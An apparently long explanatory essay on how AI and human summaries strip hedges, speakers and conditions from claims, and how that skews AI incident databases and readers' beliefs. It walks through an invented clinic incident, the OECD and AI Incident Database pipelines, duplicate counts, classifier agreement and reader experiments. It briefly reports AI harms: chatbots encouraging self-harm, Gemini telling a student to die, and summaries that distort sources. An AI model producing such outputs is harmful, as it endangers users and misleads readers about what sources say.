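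*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) presents a system for correcting the certainty expressed in answers to questions. It uses a list of hedging expressions, each paired with a distribution of language models' ratings of how confident it sounds. Given a target confidence level, the system picks expressions that match and rewrites the answer with them. For a summary, the target would have to come from the source's wording instead of the model's confidence. Estimating that target would probably be the hard part, since people agree poorly on how certain a text sounds.

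*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models to hedge their answers according to their own uncertainty, without changing the content of the answers. A summarizer trained this way might hedge a claim that its source states firmly if the model is uncertain about the claim. No published study seems to have trained a summarizer to preserve its source's level of certainty.

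Belem and colleagues propose training models on example rewrites that preserve certainty, or with rewards that penalize any shift. They also suggest putting examples in the prompt, or generating several rewrites and rejecting those that change the certainty. Du and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on their hospital notes. All of these proposals are untested. Any reward would need to penalize shifts in both directions, or the model could learn to hedge everything. Examples in the prompt can change a summary's wording. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025), Gemma 7B's ROUGE-1 score rose from 22 with one example to 35 with five, then fell to 30 with seven, but keeping or dropping a hedge barely affects ROUGE scores.

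### Checking one summary by hand

Until such tools exist, a person can check a summary against its source in a few minutes. The method below draws on the studies above, but nobody has validated it as a whole.

1. Before reading the summary, list the source's claims. For each, write down the speaker, the hedge and any condition that limits it. Starting with the source makes it easier to notice what the summary leaves out.
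2. Read only the summary and note what it says each speaker claimed. This is the hand version of the reconstruction that Cunningham and colleagues used.
3. Match the two lists. Mark each speaker as kept, lost or wrong, each hedge as the same, firmer or softer, and each condition as kept or lost.
4. Note anything in the summary that matches no claim in the source, including remarks about what a document is for. Hagar and colleagues suggest asking whether a document really makes an argument or only mentions the topic.
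5. Look at the omitted claims and ask whether leaving any of them out changes how a reader would take a claim that stayed.

Here is an invented incident story. "Brindlemoor, a chain of clinics, said its AI assistant may have sent wrong dosage reminders to 40 patients in January. The company's preliminary review found errors in 12 of 400 Spanish-language messages. A former employee alleges that managers knew about the problem in December. The company denies this. The state regulator has opened an inquiry and has so far found no evidence that the reminders harmed anyone."

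A model might summarize the source in 36 words: "Brindlemoor said its AI assistant sent wrong dosage reminders to 40 patients in January. Errors appeared in 3% of messages. A former employee and the state regulator say managers knew in December. No patients were harmed."

| Claim | Speaker | Hedge | Condition | In the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sent 40 patients wrong reminders | Brindlemoor | may have | January | hedge lost |
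| 12 of 400 messages had errors | Brindlemoor's review | preliminary | Spanish-language messages | speaker, hedge and condition lost |
| Managers knew | former employee (alleges) | none | December | speaker wrong |
| Managers did not know | Brindlemoor (denies) | none | none | left out |
| An inquiry is open | regulator | none | none | left out |
| The reminders harmed nobody | regulator | no evidence so far | none | speaker and hedge lost |

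The table treats "alleges" as part of the attribution, so that losing it doesn't count twice. Four of the six claims survive. Each remaining rate should use only the surviving claims that had the feature in the first place, as Du and colleagues do for their diagnoses:

- speakers kept: 1 of 4 (two lost, one wrong);
- hedges kept: 0 of 3, all of them firmer;
- conditions kept: 2 of 3.

A check of the numbers alone would pass the 3%, because the arithmetic is correct. The missing denial is the most serious omission because the summary still includes the accusation. Leaving out the inquiry does less damage.

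A better summary is only four words longer: "Brindlemoor said its AI assistant may have sent wrong dosage reminders to 40 patients in January. A former employee alleges that managers knew in December, which the company denies. The state regulator has so far found no evidence of harm." It also keeps four of the six claims, but it preserves every speaker, hedge and condition. It omits the error rate to make room.

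A single check like this can find the errors in one summary, but it shows very little about the tool that wrote it. A summarizer that kept half of all hedges would still lose all three in one out of eight stories like this (0.5³). Comparing two tools requires many reports, the same list of claims for both, and ideally a second person who marks the hedges independently.

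## What this can do to public understanding of AI incidents

Few people check a summary against its source, so most errors go uncorrected. Some of these errors enter databases of AI incidents, which researchers and officials use to track the harm AI is doing. Others change what readers believe. No published study seems to have traced either effect for summaries of AI risk reports. The experiments on readers described below used police reports, product reviews and other subjects, so applying their results to AI incidents is an inference.

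### How a news story becomes a database entry

The OECD, an organisation of 38 countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news about harm from AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines an *AI hazard* as an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident.

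Since November 2024, the monitor has turned news into entries in five steps:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor collects the events that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. GPT-4o mini reads Event Registry's summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
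3. The same models classify every article in the event, this time from the article's own text. If the articles disagree, the event takes the most common label among them.
4. o3-mini writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity and who suffered it. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the system picks by the outlets' national rankings.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with the new one. If none does, the monitor creates a new entry.

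Visitors to the monitor read text that a language model wrote, under a label that language models chose. Hedges can be lost at several points. They are most at risk at the first filter, because it relies on a summary of the event and discards events before any model reads the articles.

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies more on people. According to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), anyone can submit a report, humans review it, and humans and software classify it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes editors who have spent years developing their guidelines.

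The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. It calls a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected an *issue*. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) introduced these definitions. Under the current rules, in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), editors write a short title and a description of about 500 characters, adding "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly" when the evidence warrants it. They write titles in the past tense, which avoids the present-tense generalizations that Peters and Chin-Yee counted in model summaries.

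Neither the OECD nor the AI Incident Database verifies every claim it records. The OECD warns that its entries may repeat errors in the news, and Atherton and McGregor write that the AI Incident Database records public allegations without deciding whether each one is true. Unlike the OECD's definition of an incident, the database's definition includes the word "alleged", so that word applies to every entry even when a title omits it.

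Other sources define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of AI controversies, includes events that could cause harm, and that a 2025 report by Dixon and Frase counts near misses as incidents. The total depends on whose definition the writer used, which is reason enough to attribute a sentence such as "AI incidents rose last year."

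### What one missing word changes

The table applies the two main sets of definitions to four versions of a story about voice cloning, the use of software to imitate a real person's voice.

| What the report says | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice tricked a customer into sending money | incident | incident |
| A lawsuit alleges that a cloned voice tricked a customer into sending money | depends on how the model treats an allegation | incident, with "allegedly" in the title |
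| A customer was about to send money to a cloned voice when a bank employee stepped in | probably a hazard | incident (near harm) |
| Researchers warn that cloned voices could trick customers | probably a hazard | issue |

A summary that drops "could" from the last version moves the story into a different category in both databases. Dropping "alleges" would not change the category in the AI Incident Database, which accepts allegations, but an editor working from that summary might leave "allegedly" out of the title. In the OECD monitor, dropping "alleges" might determine whether the story counts as an incident.

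The OECD's steps could turn the invented story about Brindlemoor, the clinic chain whose AI assistant may have sent patients wrong dosage reminders, into a record of actual harm. Suppose three outlets cover it. One quotes the regulator, who has found no evidence of harm. The other two publish short AI-written versions that change "reminders that could have harmed 40 patients" to "reminders that harmed 40 patients". GPT-4o would probably label the first article a hazard and the other two incidents, so the majority label would make the event an incident. o3-mini then writes the entry from the same three articles and might well call it "AI Assistant Harms 40 Patients", although no patient, regulator or company has said that anyone was harmed.

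Voting protects against this kind of error only if the outlets make their mistakes independently. If each article has a probability p of losing the "could", the probability that at least two of the three lose it is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

Suppose three news outlets each have a 25% chance, an illustrative figure, of getting the same claim wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time. But many outlets republish the same agency story, and if all three copied the same text, the probability would stay at 25%. If each independent report were more likely to be wrong than right, relying on the majority would make an error more likely.

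An editor at the AI Incident Database would be more likely to notice the conflict, because the guide asks for at least one source that clearly supports the claim of harm. But if the only report submitted were one of the short versions, the editor would have to look for the regulator's statement.

Researchers who reuse these databases must also decide what such words mean. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. The researchers had language models screen the OECD's entries again and keep only those that reported harm that had occurred. They counted harm alleged in a lawsuit, complaint or investigation, but not feared harm. Under that rule, dropping "could" adds an incident to the data, but dropping "alleges" does not change the count. The researchers acknowledge that incident databases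 mix allegations with established facts.

### Counting the same event many times

Even when summaries preserve every hedge, the number of entries in an incident database is a poor guide to the number of events. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. They then used a language model to find entries about cases in the United States in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, and inspected the results. They also estimated the real number of such conversations from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use.

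| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases | 1 | 3 |
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |

Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose nearly tenfold, while individual cases in both databases tripled. Many of the extra entries were duplicates or "composite narratives", the researchers' term for stories about a general pattern rather than a particular event.

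Many of the duplicates probably arise because the monitor adds new articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles may end up as separate events. A death, a lawsuit months afterwards and a settlement a year later could become three incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared similar records up to 45 days apart. They also told their model to keep records separate when in doubt, because they considered a duplicate less damaging than a wrong merge, which erases an incident. The AI Incident Database's editors add later reports to the existing entry, whatever the delay.

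For each matching entry in the AI Incident Database, the language model estimated how many times the harm had occurred, and its estimates for 2025 added up to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that total came from two general reports, one on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal ideation and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that appeared designed to promote harm. Neither figure is a count of people whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt themselves. A summary that quoted the total without explaining its origin would present a measure of users in distress as a count of victims.

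The conversation estimates suggest that chatbots responded badly in 60% of relevant conversations in 2024 (2.4 million of 4 million) and 33% in 2025 (4 million of 12 million). Total harm grew because far more people were using chatbots. These estimates extend OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, which is a large assumption, and Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that harm per conversation fell while use rose at only 59%. Still, the best available estimate is that chatbots became less dangerous to talk to, while a reader who saw only that database entries had risen from 8 to 77 would probably conclude that they had become much more dangerous. If the estimate of 4 million bad responses is roughly right, the databases also miss nearly all of the harm.

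Allmendinger and colleagues studied securities filings and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of the AI incidents in them. That leaves news stories as the main public record, with few other sources to correct their errors.

### How often the sorting goes wrong

The OECD gives no error rate for its classifier, and the rate could matter a great deal because so few events qualify. Its methodology gives the number of new incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 in another, out of about 1,000 AI-related events. If the models wrongly accepted just 1% of the remaining 970 to 990 events, they would add about ten false entries a day, as many as the lower of those two figures. The check on individual articles should remove some of them, but nobody outside the project can tell how many.

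Measurements of related tasks are mixed. Three people classified autonomous vehicle injuries and compared their answers with those of Mengesha and colleagues' tool, which runs on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four people did the same for chatbots. Agreement between the model and a person averaged 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots on Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between two people averaged 0.56 and 0.68, respectively. The researchers call this a sanity check because it rests on a few comparisons and one run of the model. According to MIT's *Incident View*, which presents another classifier's labels for reports in the AI Incident Database, that classifier agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but some incidents are probably still in the wrong category.

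Finer distinctions are harder to label. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label how companies, courts and others had responded to incidents. On 300 records, the model's full set of labels exactly matched one human annotator's 48.3% of the time and another's 55.0%. Exact matches are hard to achieve because the scheme has 32 subcategories and a record can have several, so sorting incidents from hazards should be easier. The study also represents each of its 9,705 entries by one media article, so if that article states an accusation as fact, the data include no second article to check it against. The researchers claim only that someone reported a response, not that the company carried it out.

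None of these checks measures how often a language model classifies a possible harm as an actual one, which is the most relevant error here. Researchers could run a simple test by taking a few hundred news stories about hazards, deleting the "could" or "may" from half of them, and counting how many change category.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Using shares reduces the effect of overall growth in AI news, but it doesn't correct for duplicates being more common in some themes than others. Themes that produce long lawsuits, such as harm from chatbots, will tend to have more duplicates.

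### What readers remember and do

Most people never open an incident database. They form their impressions of incidents from summaries, and a few experiments have measured the effects of inaccurate summaries.

The experiment closest to an incident report used a police report. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and gave them an AI-generated report of it the next day. Errors in such a report can distort people's memory and perceptions of an incident, according to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Two safeguards, including actively reviewing the report, gave partial protection.

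The participants had already read a correct account, an advantage that readers of AI news usually lack. Someone who learns about METR's review of Anthropic from a summary has nothing to compare it with. The summary cannot distort that person's memory in the same way, but if it contains an error, the incorrect version is the only one they know.

A different experiment found a weaker effect for plain summaries. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that people who read a misleading AI summary recalled slightly more false details than people who read an honest one or none, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who discussed the material with a misleading chatbot formed the most false memories and were the least confident in what they recalled. This would make AI assistants riskier than static summaries,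 since a reader who asks follow-up questions can receive the same error in several forms.

Summaries can also influence choices. In a study by computer scientists at the University of California San Diego, 70 people read either original product reviews or language model summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the reviews. The models changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases. For the experiment, the researchers chose extreme examples, such as negative reviews that had become positive.

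Selecting extreme summaries limits what the result shows about average ones. If only the summaries that changed a review's sentiment affected buying, and all of them affected it as much as the extreme ones did, an average summary would raise purchases by at most 8 or 9 percentage points (0.265 × 32 ≈ 8.5). The models were also small or old, and the best known was GPT-3.5. The result is good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change what people decide, but we can learn little from it about how often that happens.

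UC San Diego's news article, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, also loses some of the study's conditions in its opening. It says customers are "32% more likely to buy a product" after reading a chatbot's summary. The gap was 32 percentage points (84% versus 52%), which means summary readers were about 62% more likely to buy. The present tense also extends the result from 70 participants to customers in general. The article mentions that the researchers had picked extreme cases only several paragraphs later, so a summarizer working from the opening would miss it.

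Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results. (This is a different Xu from the one who audited Google's AI Overviews.) Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either the benefits or the harms of the subject. The summaries influenced what people thought. A summary of an AI risk report could have the same effect without any false statements, by including the reassuring findings and leaving out the worrying ones.

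Readers may not notice how much AI summaries influence them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw an AI summary and a customer's review of the same product, in either order, and each could be positive or negative. The AI summary was more influential than the review about twice as often as participants ranked it higher for influence. People who say they are skeptical of AI summaries may try to discount them and still be swayed.

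The same paper describes earlier research in which AI summaries led people to see polarized discussions on social media as balanced. The invented midpoint between Anthropic and METR ("experts consider the risk low to moderate") could leave the same impression.

Readers can also learn less from a summary than from reading sources, even when the summary contains no errors. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about subjects such as gardening, health and scams from either a chatbot or ordinary web search. According to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*, the chatbot users learned faster but gave fewer concrete facts afterwards. When participants wrote advice from what they had learned, other people found the chatbot users' advice less informative and less trustworthy. PsyPost's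 *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* covers the same research, which included a test with Google's AI Overviews.

Most scope conditions are concrete facts. If people who read summaries remember fewer concrete facts, even a summary that includes every condition may leave them remembering only the claim, which they will then repeat without its conditions. The experiments did not test this, because they did not measure which kinds of fact participants forgot.

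### Whether a warning label helps

Apple's news summaries now come with a warning, and many chatbots display a similar notice, but such notices may achieve little. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading made no difference. A stronger warning, given beforehand to discredit AI as a source, reduced people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the specific misinformation afterwards did help.

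By that finding, incident databases have one advantage over chatbots, because every visitor sees the same entry and someone can spot a missing "alleged" and have it put back. An assistant's answers are much harder to correct because the wording changes almost every time, as the audit of Google's Overviews found. A newspaper that wanted to correct an Overview of its AI reporting would first have to find out what readers had seen.

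The number of people this affects depends on how often people see a summary before or instead of a report. Google displayed an Overview for about 14% of the trending searches in that audit, but few of them concerned technology. The share of people who learn about AI incidents from such summaries is unknown.

### When a sound warning looks doubtful

Summaries can also mislead by making a well-supported warning sound like speculation. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) tested how an AI's wording affects belief by varying how much detail it gave and how confident it sounded. Responses with medium or high confidence shifted people's beliefs more than responses with low confidence, but only the medium-confidence responses made people significantly more likely to switch sides. Beliefs also shifted more among people whose initial belief was weak and among those who received more detailed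 responses.

If the same holds for summaries, understating confidence might reduce a report's influence more than overstating confidence would increase it. Changing "METR's best guess" to "METR confirmed" raises the statement from medium to high confidence, which did not make statements more persuasive in that experiment. Changing it to "METR could not exclude that the risk was low" makes it a low-confidence statement, which people paid less attention to.

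There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. The AI in the experiment was expressing its own confidence, while a summary reports someone else's. Inflated confidence can also do harm without changing anyone's mind. A reader who already believes the risk is low and sees "METR confirmed" may stop looking for evidence, and that effect would not be included in a count of changed opinions.

Over-hedging could weaken findings such as METR's verdict that Anthropic's report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. A cautious summarizer might write that METR "suggested the report may have some limitations". Every report has limitations, so a reader would learn nothing from this and might reasonably conclude that METR had found nothing seriously wrong.

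Over-hedging is less common than inflation in most rewriting experiments, but it does happen, particularly when the prompt asks for text that will withstand expert criticism. Companies and newsrooms worried about libel or embarrassment have good reasons to write such prompts.

Summaries can also affect the public record. In their study of securities filings, Allmendinger and colleagues treated a passage as describing actual harm if the company wrote that AI "has in the past and may in the future" cause it, and as hypothetical if the company wrote only that it could. A summarizer that shortened the longer phrase to "may" would turn an admission into a standard warning. Someone checking only for inflated claims would miss the error, because the summary would look more cautious than the original.

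Similar losses could remove events from the incident databases. One entry in Allmendinger and colleagues' data concerns Google's Gemini chatbot, which in November 2024 told a student to die. If a summary reported that Gemini "may have produced a concerning message", a classifier meant to detect harm that has occurred might label the event a hazard or drop it. If only one outlet had quoted the message and the others had copied the softer version, the OECD's majority vote would then go against that outlet.

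Human editors also hedge claims that don't need it. McGregor shows an early entry in the AI Incident Database with the title "Microsoft's TayBot Allegedly Posts Racist, Sexist, and Anti-Semitic Content to Twitter". Microsoft apologised for those posts in 2016, so nobody disputes that its chatbot made them. If editors use "allegedly" for admitted events, readers can't rely on the word to tell them when an accusation is unproven. In the current guide, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to keep allegations distinct from facts "while stating clearly what sources establish", which in Tay's case would mean removing "allegedly".
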